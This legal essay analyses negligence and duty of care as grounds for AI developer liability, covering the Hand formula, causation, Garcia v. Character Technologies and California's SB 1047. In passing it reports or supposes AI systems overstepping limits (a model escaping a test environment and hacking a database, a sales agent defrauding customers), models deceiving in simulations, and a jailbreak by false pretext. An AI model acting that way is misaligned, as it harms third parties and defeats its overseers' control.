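# Negligence and the duty of care as a basis for AI developer liability

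## What negligence requires and when an AI developer owes a duty of care

Negligence is the part of tort law that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, judges make most of this law state by state as they decide cases, though legislatures can change it. Negligence applies to new technologies without a special statute, so it already applies to companies that build and release AI systems.

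Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a reporter, or lead drafter, of an American Law Institute project on the subject. The institute is a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law US courts often follow.

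### The four elements

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damages. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give an example that can illustrate all four. A company asks its new model to write a computer worm, to test whether it can. The worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world. Suppose it ruins the control computers at a factory.

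The factory first needs a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a certain kind of harm to certain people. It has never dealt with the AI company, but that doesn't matter: the company could foresee that an escaped worm would damage strangers' machines. Next comes breach, which is conduct that falls short of the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. If a careful laboratory would have run the test on computers with no outside connection, and this one did not, the factory has a good argument. (Courts weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the burden of preventing it, a comparison known as the Hand formula.)

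To prove causation, the factory must show that proper containment would have saved its computers, and that the risk of this kind of harm is what made the containment careless. It must also prove damages, meaning a loss that the law compensates, which here is the cost of repair. If nothing escapes from an equally careless test, nobody has a claim.

The example is now plausible. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

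Under strict liability, one of two alternatives to negligence, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even without proof of carelessness, so the factory would not have to prove breach. US courts impose strict liability on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, but they note that courts rarely add to it.

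Products liability is the body of law on harm from defective products, partly strict and partly based on fault. It applies only to products, and courts have not settled whether software is one. According to Fathom, an AI policy organisation, negligence usually governs harm from intangible services, while a stricter standard often governs mass-produced physical goods. Even if software were a product, products liability would do little to help the factory, because the company never sold or distributed the worm. Ramakrishnan emphasises that negligence covers cases outside products liability, including models used only inside a company, stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and many free releases.

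### The general duty and how exposed developers are

When the harm is physical injury or property damage, it is usually easy to decide whether a duty of care exists. Everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. No contract is needed, so a bystander has the same protection as a customer.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), concludes that developers face considerable liability for harm their models cause, especially if they develop or release those models without rigorous safety procedures. The general duty of care applies to developers by default, even if no legislature passes a rule about AI.

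It is much harder to predict how courts will apply negligence law to AI developers. Each state has its own tort law, and complicated rules decide which state's law governs a dispute. Lay juries then apply a standard as loose as "reasonable care" to facts no jury has seen before. A harm that spreads across the country could bring dozens of expensive suits under different rules, enough in a bad case to bankrupt the developer. Legal costs also push developers and their insurers to settle before a verdict, which leaves the law vague. The RAND report finds the most uncertainty where a third party misuses a model. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling foreseeable harm by someone else, but they differ on how foreseeable the harm must be. Some reject such claims even when the harm was foreseeable, as several have in suits against gun makers.

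Developers can reduce their exposure to liability by taking care. The report lists testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them away from unsafe behaviour, monitoring how customers use them, protecting the weights from theft, and releasing models in ways that make the safeguards hard to remove. These steps make harm less likely, and they make a finding of carelessness less likely if harm occurs anyway. According to the report, uncertainty about liability could also make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the risk.

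Ramakrishnan contributed to all three of these analyses, so their agreement should not count as three independent opinions. The general duty is settled law, but it would be useful to compare their predictions about how courts will apply it with those from another school of thought.

### Money, distress and failure to act

The duty of care is much narrower for losses other than physical injury and property damage. While the factory in the earlier example is shut, the café across the road loses its lunch trade. This loss is as real and foreseeable as the factory's, but negligence law generally doesn't compensate the café because the loss is purely economic, meaning that it does not result from damage to the café's own property.

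Ramakrishnan traces the rule against recovery for purely financial loss to two decisions. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court denied recovery to a company that lost money because a dry dock had damaged someone else's steamboat. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that careless accountants owed no duty to a lender who had relied on their audit of a borrower. A contract or other special relationship can create such a duty, but without one, courts fear that defendants could be liable to an unlimited number of people.

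Ramakrishnan uses a hypothetical to show how the rule could limit AI developers' liability. A model repeatedly breaks into a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. A human intruder might be violating a federal computer-crime statute, but on his reading, ordinary tort law gives the company no claim against the developer.

Emotional harm gets slightly more protection. People can sometimes recover if the defendant's carelessness put them in physical danger, or if they watched a close relative die because of it. A few relationships also carry a duty, such as the one between a mortician and the dead person's family. Selling someone a product rarely does. In one New Jersey case, vegetarians sued a restaurant over their distress at being served meat, and the court found that the restaurant had owed them no duty.

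The common law has no general duty to rescue, warn or protect a stranger, and exceptions depend on a relationship such as a hospital's custody of a patient. OpenAI relies on this rule in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The line between acting and failing to act is hard to draw for chatbots. Releasing one is an act, but letting a conversation continue after it becomes dangerous can look like either an act or a failure to act.

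### A fraudulent sales agent and a sexualised chatbot

Ramakrishnan tests these limits on two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. In the other, a chatbot foreseeably draws a minor into highly sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. He argues that existing doctrine gives neither victim a negligence claim, however careless the developer was, because the customer lost only money and the child suffered only emotional harm that falls outside the recognised exceptions.

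The fraud makes no difference because the law treats the developer as someone who merely caused a financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and chatters about the markets. A listener who invests on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and current doctrine does not distinguish the parrot from the sales agent.

The law could recognise a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss, but that duty would be too broad. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, and few people think they should be able to sue over it. A general duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil turned to crime. The law could instead hold developers liable for a model's wrongs, as employers are for their employees'. Ramakrishnan rejects that too, partly because it would miss others who may be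 at fault, such as a testing firm that botched its checks.

His own, narrower proposal is that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. This would still be negligence, so the defrauded customer would have to show that the developer had been careless, for instance by never testing whether the agent would lie to close a sale.

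He offers several grounds for it. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating because they relied on those promises. Courts have created new torts before when the law no longer matched ordinary moral views, as they did for invasion of privacy. They are also more willing to protect people from economic loss where one side depends heavily on the other. The developer also made the agent, so it is more closely connected to the wrong than an employer who merely hired a wrongdoer. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them.

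The argument from promises looks the weakest of these. A person who wants to enforce a promise must normally have relied on it, and Ramakrishnan concedes that victims could have trouble showing that they did. The New York case is better support, but the bank there had reason to know that this particular employee was a risk. The analogy is strongest where a developer's own tests had caught the model deceiving people, and weaker where the behaviour surprised the developer. Ramakrishnan replies that researchers have already seen frontier models deceive in simulations, so every developer is on notice. That may be enough for foreseeability in general, but it is less clear that a court would find it enough to depart from a century of precedent on economic loss.

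A Rhode Island bill would have gone further than Ramakrishnan's version, which focuses on the developer's own carelessness, and imposed something close to strict liability. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), developers would have had to pay for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had taken considerable care.

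### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued an early ruling on a chatbot developer's duty of care in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded the company after Google cited its safety policies in refusing to release their earlier chatbot.

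Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. According to her complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

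The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a court takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling does not establish what happened or who was careless.

The company argued that it owed no duty of care because it had no special relationship with the boy. The judge accepted part of this. Under Florida law, someone without custody or control of a person has no duty to prevent that person's suicide, and Garcia conceded that the company did not have physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but cited no authority for that.

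She won on the general duty instead. Florida's Supreme Court held in 1992 that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and a later decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. The complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew the dangers. The judge reasoned that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so they owed a duty to reduce it or to see that people were protected from it.

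That reasoning treats the company's alleged wrong as an act, releasing the app as it was, rather than just a failure to save one user. Other claimants can use the same reasoning, but it rests on Florida's unusually broad formula and takes up only a few lines of the order. It also depends on the kind of harm. A death falls within the general duty, but if the boy had survived and suffered only distress, his claim would probably have run into the limits that concern Ramakrishnan. The only claim the judge dismissed was Garcia's own claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at her and did not happen in front of her.

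The defendants relied mainly on free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects listeners as well as speakers, and the judge agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when an AI model selects which content to remove.

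FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls this analysis cursory. The free-speech group points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has force because the Constitution can bar liability even where tort law recognizes a duty. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who were poisoned after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia, partly out of concern for free speech. The Florida judge left the question open, and a court that sided with developers on it could end many chatbot suits before any argument about care.

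The judge allowed products liability claims based on the app's design but not on what the characters said, because courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. The products liability and negligence claims therefore both went forward, as did the claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology and computing power.

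In January 2026, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury heard the claims. The order still stands, but only as one trial judge's view of Florida law, which other courts may follow or ignore. It remains undecided whether the company took reasonable care. Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

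### How English law finds a duty

English courts use the same four elements but have argued more openly about how to recognise a duty. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares relying on audited accounts that it said were wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the auditors owed it no duty. Lord Bridge's speech became famous for three requirements: the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be sufficiently close ("proximate"), and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable.

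For years lower courts applied those three stages to every case. The Supreme Court corrected them in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), in which police officers knocked over an elderly passer-by while arresting a suspected drug dealer. Lord Reed explained that a court should follow earlier cases where they already establish a duty. It should go further only in a new kind of case, by reasoning by analogy from the precedents and asking whether extending the law would be fair, just and reasonable. The officers had injured the passer-by through their own actions, so the ordinary duty of care applied.

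The result for an AI developer is much the same as in the United States. If a carelessly built system physically injures someone, an English court has plenty of precedent for finding that the developer owed a duty of care. The victim of the fraudulent sales agent would need to show more, typically that the developer had assumed responsibility towards them. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, warned in a 2025 discussion paper that AI could create "liability gaps", where no person is legally responsible for a harm. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

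### Duties that legislatures create

Statutes can create a duty where judges have not. They can also support an ordinary negligence suit. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Garcia also made this argument, relying on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16, and the judge let the claim proceed.

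California has gone furthest towards giving injured people a claim of their own. Ramakrishnan lists a 2025 statute, SB 243, that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which fills part of the gap for emotional harm. Another, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish or adopt safety protocols. These must address, among other risks, a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The wording is very close to Ramakrishnan's proposed duty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have spelled out a developer's duty of reasonable care, as Lawfare noted, but the governor vetoed it.

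The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services on which users share content to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act does not expressly give injured users a right to damages for a breach.

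The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, because Parliament designed it around material that people post or search for. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that users create and share with one another, as on Character.AI, and AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with its user and does not search the web might not be covered. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

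Colorado's AI Act of 2024 used the language of negligence to address algorithmic discrimination, a harm that negligence law barely covers. Someone whom an algorithm unfairly turns down for a loan or a job has suffered no physical injury, so the general duty of care is little help. The act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in such decisions, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, amid a long fight over whether to rewrite it. Its 2024 wording is better read as a model for a statutory duty than as settled Colorado law. That wording also left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it.

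## What counts as reasonable care in building and releasing AI

Once a duty of care exists, the argument usually moves to breach, which is whether the developer took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A developer's good intentions and best efforts are no defence. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had followed his own best judgment. The court rejected that test because a standard that varied with each person's judgment would be too vague to apply.

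The standard of care is objective. Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the law expects the same care from a newly licensed teenager as from a professional racing driver. Likewise, a hobbyist who builds a model has to know what any reasonably prudent model-builder would know, including common techniques. Developers don't have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. The standard also varies with the job. A court might expect the person who designs a model to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and expect much less of someone who cleans the training data.

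### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her ropes carelessly, and all six barges drifted off. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence.

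The men from the tug had clearly been careless. The harder issue was whether the barge's owner had also been careless and so had to bear part of the loss. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P multiplied by L.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard in a busy wartime harbour during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. The owner therefore recovered all of its loss from the collision but only two thirds of its loss from the sinking.

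P multiplied by L is the expected loss, the average loss if the same situation occurred many times. AI developers usually choose among several levels of precaution, so it is useful to compare the extra cost of each further step with the extra expected loss it averts. Ramakrishnan uses figures in an argument about insolvency that show how this works. A model has a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million in total and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

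The first $10 million averts $2 billion of expected loss. The next $40 million averts another $1 billion, and the last $150 million averts $800 million. Each step averts far more loss than it costs, so a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would be in breach. Comparing only the totals could give the wrong answer. Suppose a fourth regime cost $500 million and cut the risk to 0.05%. Its total cost would be well below the $3.9 billion it averted, but its last $300 million would avert only $100 million, so under the formula a developer would not have to adopt it.

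These calculations require a value for P, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate it, and experts can disagree by a factor of a thousand. The table shows the results for the same three steps if every risk in the example is 10, 100 or 1,000 times smaller.

| Risk with no safety regime | Averted by the first $10 million | Averted by the next $40 million | Averted by the last $150 million | Regime required |
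|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | Comprehensive |
| 0.2% | $200 million | $100 million | $80 million | Advanced |
| 0.02% | $20 million | $10 million | $8 million | Basic |
| 0.002% | $2 million | $1 million | $0.8 million | None |

The formula can therefore require every precaution or none, depending on whose estimate a court accepts. This doesn't entitle a developer to pick the lowest estimate. A developer that thought all four rows equally likely should buy the comprehensive regime, because the last $150 million of spending would avert about $222 million in harm on average. But the claimant has to prove carelessness on the balance of probabilities, and a jury that relied only on the row it found most believable might excuse a developer that had bought much less.

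B is also hard to measure, because it includes the benefits other people lose when a developer takes the precaution. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer trains an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) so that it cannot help cause a pandemic, and the model becomes less useful for legitimate biology. He thinks one of the main advantages of negligence over strict liability is that negligence can take such benefits into account. If a developer had to pay for every overdose that followed a question about safe doses of a common medicine, it would have reason to make its model refuse such questions far too often.

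Juries don't usually see the Hand formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. Lawyers can still use Hand's reasoning to organise their evidence, but a jury may react badly to a company that put a price on deaths and decided to accept them.

### When a whole industry falls behind

In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) refused to let an industry set its own standard of care, so it may not be enough for a developer to show that it did what its competitors did. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale came up, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey. Radio weather warnings would have sent them into shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios. The others relied on crew members' own sets, and the sets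 on these two tugs were broken.

The tug owner lost. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A good radio receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. Hand found no general custom, because some tugs had radios and others did not, although the case is sometimes described as overruling a settled one. To find the owner liable, it was enough that a few owners had seen the need for radios and the rest had been slow.

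AI developers are in a similar position, because some take precautions that others don't. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic held back a model with unusual hacking abilities in April 2026 and gave it first to selected organisations, including some that look after critical infrastructure. If a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone at once and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital could cite Anthropic's limited release as evidence that such caution was feasible. The competitor would reply that a model's safeguards are less dependable than a radio. The UK's AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some take much longer to defeat.

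### Safety documents as evidence

Industry custom remains important evidence, but it is not decisive. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a strong sign of negligence. Complying with regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient, unless a legislature says otherwise.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. No generally applicable law requires developers to follow it, but a claimant can cite it as evidence of reasonable practice. The researchers also expect thorough documentation to reduce careful developers' exposure to liability.

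The argument is right in principle, but this framework may not be much use in court. Choi notes that it lists broad values such as safety, fairness and explainability, and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". According to the framework itself, experts do not agree on how to measure these values reliably. A developer could follow the framework without making its model much safer, and a claimant would struggle to prove that the developer had not followed it.

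A developer's own published safety framework is often more specific, setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosures that let a claimant compare what a company promised with what it did, and with what its competitors promised. California's legislature also wrote in SB 53's findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which is close to Hand's reasoning.

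A developer's breach of its own rules is evidence of carelessness, but not proof. If it were proof, companies with the most ambitious rules would face the greatest risk of liability, and they would have reason to promise less. Following the rules is not a complete defence either, since the rules may be too weak.

Both sides use this kind of evidence in the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI cites its testing before release, a published safety scorecard and the "reasonable steps" it took to build in safeguards. According to the complaint, the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release, and its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. If the allegation is true, the scorecard is much weaker evidence, because a jury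 would want to know how good the tests behind it were.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

In 2024 California came close to writing the standard of care for the largest models into statute. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, as The Hill reported. An earlier version of the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. The change moved the focus of the duty from the model's behavior, which its developer may be unable to vouch for, to the developer's own conduct, which courts are used to judging.

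The bill defined critical harm narrowly:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

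To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol and whether it had followed it. The court would also have compared the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and looked at how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risks. No single factor would have been conclusive. The comparison with other developers made custom relevant but not decisive, as in the tugboat case.

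The bill would have let the state attorney general sue, according to CFO Dive. It would not have given injured people a new right to sue, but they could still have sued for ordinary negligence. Developers would also have had to submit to outside audits, as The Decoder reported, and be able to shut down models under their control.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that it would "stifle innovation" and drive talent out of the state, as reported in Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Another objection was that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued in June 2024 that only specific applications should create liability. Ramakrishnan says the idea that developers should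 never be liable for misuse of their models is indefensible as both law and policy.

Choi welcomed the bill's wording because it directed attention to the people who build AI. He also pointed out that courts could hear negligence claims without the bill. Large developers therefore already had to take reasonable care, which weakens the predictions that the bill would be disastrous. Its main contribution would have been a list of factors, a public enforcer and obligations that applied before anyone was hurt, rather than the duty itself.

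Both chambers passed the bill, by 48 votes to 16 and 30 to 9 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards even to the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

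Neither reason counts against a reasonable care standard, because ordinary negligence has no size threshold and requires less care where the risk is lower. The governor's criticism is stronger against the bill's fixed requirements, such as audits, which depended on the model's size and would have applied no matter how harmless its use.

### Judging developers as professionals

Choi suspects that ordinary reasonableness may be the wrong test for AI, at least while methods are changing quickly. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by whether they departed from an established custom of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought even if most practitioners think it is mistaken. Choi argues that this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better, because it leaves room for different approaches until developers know which ones work.

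The proposal would give AI developers the deference that Hand denied to tug owners. Choi sees two safeguards against abuse. Experts would have to testify in court about the custom, which would make industry practice public. Courts could also still condemn practices that are obviously bad even without an expert. He suggests compiling a list of such practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

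AI development probably lacks the settled norms that this standard needs. Choi acknowledges that software engineers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable development, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. He also notes, in favor of shared norms, that commercial AI systems use fairly similar methods and that relatively few people have the skills and money to build them. But that is agreement about how to make a model work, and a claimant needs agreement about how long to test it and what results should stop a release.

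Incentives are also a problem. Medical custom comes from a large profession with its own training, licensing and duties to patients. A few companies racing each other dominate frontier AI, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's carelessness can weaken the others' reasons to be careful. If they all cut their testing from months to a week, a week of testing becomes the custom.

Choi does not consider a licence essential to professional status, but he expects AI professionals would need individual or group malpractice insurance, which did not exist when he wrote. It may also be getting harder to say whose professional judgment a court should examine. Ramakrishnan notes that leading developers already use their own models to speed up and automate research, and that several aim to automate it completely.

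### Judging the machine as if it were a person

In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that when a machine does a person's job more safely than people do, its maker should no longer be strictly liable. A court would judge the machine's act rather than the developer's conduct, asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been negligent. Abbott intends this lighter rule to encourage companies to replace people with safer machines. Once such machines are practical substitutes, he would hold people to the machines' standard. A doctor who insisted on reading scans unaided might then be negligent for making an ordinary human mistake.

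The proposal is hard to apply to errors that no human would make. Suppose an AI system misses two tumours in every thousand scans and radiologists miss five, but one of the system's two is a large tumour that any trainee would have seen. If the court looks only at that error, the system was negligent, and its developer pays even though patients as a group were safer. If the court looks at the system's overall record, the patient gets nothing for a mistake that would have won a case against a doctor. Either way, the court does not consider whether the developer could have found the flaw with a cheap test, which is the first thing a court would ask in an ordinary negligence case.

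Ramakrishnan raises further problems for any standard based on error rates. If nearly every competent doctor relies on the same diagnostic model, the profession's error rate becomes the model's own, so the model can never do worse than the standard. Some tasks also have no sensible human comparison. He imagines an agent that is asked to build a replacement for TikTok and fills the site with illegal pornography it has generated. It is hard to say how often a human would normally make that mistake.

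His more basic objection is that a standard like Abbott's is in substance a form of strict liability, not negligence. Holding a developer liable for its model's "negligence" amounts to vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The developer could test thoroughly, follow the best practice in the industry and still have to pay.

Judging only the model's conduct can also let a careless developer escape liability. Suppose a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon by persuading it that the purpose is defensive. If the model was as careful as a reasonable person would have been with the same information, the victims would lose their case, even if the developer had failed to install monitoring that would have exposed the lie.

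Abbott's rule would reduce the burden on makers of machines that are already subject to strict liability. But it could increase the burden on developers of general-purpose models, who for now are clearly liable only for negligence, by making even careful developers liable for their models' mistakes.

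## Proving that the developer's carelessness caused the harm

A claimant who proves that a developer was careless can still lose, because the carelessness must also have caused the harm. Suppose a developer plans to have pharmacists check its chatbot's advice about medicines, but skips this check to launch on time. The chatbot tells a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin that he can safely add ibuprofen for his back pain. The combination can cause severe bleeding, and he ends up in hospital.

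The plaintiff first has to prove but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The record of his conversation with the AI should help him, unless he had already been taking both drugs for years.

Tortious-aspect causation is more demanding because the careless part of the conduct, not just the conduct as a whole, must have caused the harm. The careless part here was skipping the test, not offering a chatbot. The man must therefore show that the pharmacists would have caught the error during the test, and that the developer would then have corrected it or delayed the launch.

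Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Bleeding qualifies because the test was meant to catch dangerous drug advice. If the man had slipped on ice and broken his wrist on his way to buy the ibuprofen, the advice would be a but-for cause of the injury, but the developer would not have to pay for it.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she came off her anti-seizure medication. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. To win in negligence, the claimants would have to identify what OpenAI should have done differently and show that it would have helped.

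### Would the test have changed anything?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks claimants will often be unable to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their injury. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he writes that the claimant must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building or deploying the system does not count. Part of his argument, as Ramakrishnan explains it, is that nobody can trace the chain of causes through a model's inner workings, so it is hard to connect a missing test with a particular bad answer. Many tort scholars have concluded that AI's opacity will usually make negligence infeasible to prove, according to an abstract by Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog.

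Causation would be hard to prove even if models were transparent, because tests and repairs work only some of the time. Suppose an untested chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 10 of every 1,000 conversations about blood thinners. The skipped test had an 80% chance of exposing the flaw, and a repair would have cut the rate from 10 to 4. With the test, the expected rate would have been 5.2 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10), so the chance that testing would have prevented the man's injury is 48%. He loses because he must show that testing would more likely than not have prevented it, even though skipping the test nearly doubled his risk.

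The developer can't defend itself by saying it would have ignored a bad result. In the English case of *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, and said she would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come. The House of Lords said this answer fails if not inserting the tube would itself have been careless.

Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts have met such difficulties before and have often relaxed the burden of proof. For example, it is hard to prove that an injured person would have obeyed a warning that nobody gave, so many judges apply a "heeding presumption", which lets the claimant reach the jury on fairly weak evidence. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was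 missing. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have found him.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is the closest precedent for a case in which a developer skipped a test. A naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. The drug might have caused the disease even at the correct dose, so her family had to show that the excess caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that accident happens, a court can find causation on that basis. Ramakrishnan notes that Calabresi's formulation may be unusually generous to claimants, but he finds the same tendency throughout negligence law. Juries usually decide breach and causation together in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help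 prove both.

These precedents help claimants most when the missing precaution was meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Skipping a test for hacking ability, for example, does not raise the chance of bad drug advice. Whether the relaxed rules apply also depends on the court, so a claimant cannot count on them when deciding whether to sue.

Opacity may be less of an obstacle than Weil suggests, because experts can run the skipped test years later if the developer has kept the version that gave the advice. They don't have to understand how the model works to see whether pharmacists would have noticed the error. It is harder to reconstruct how well a repair would have worked.

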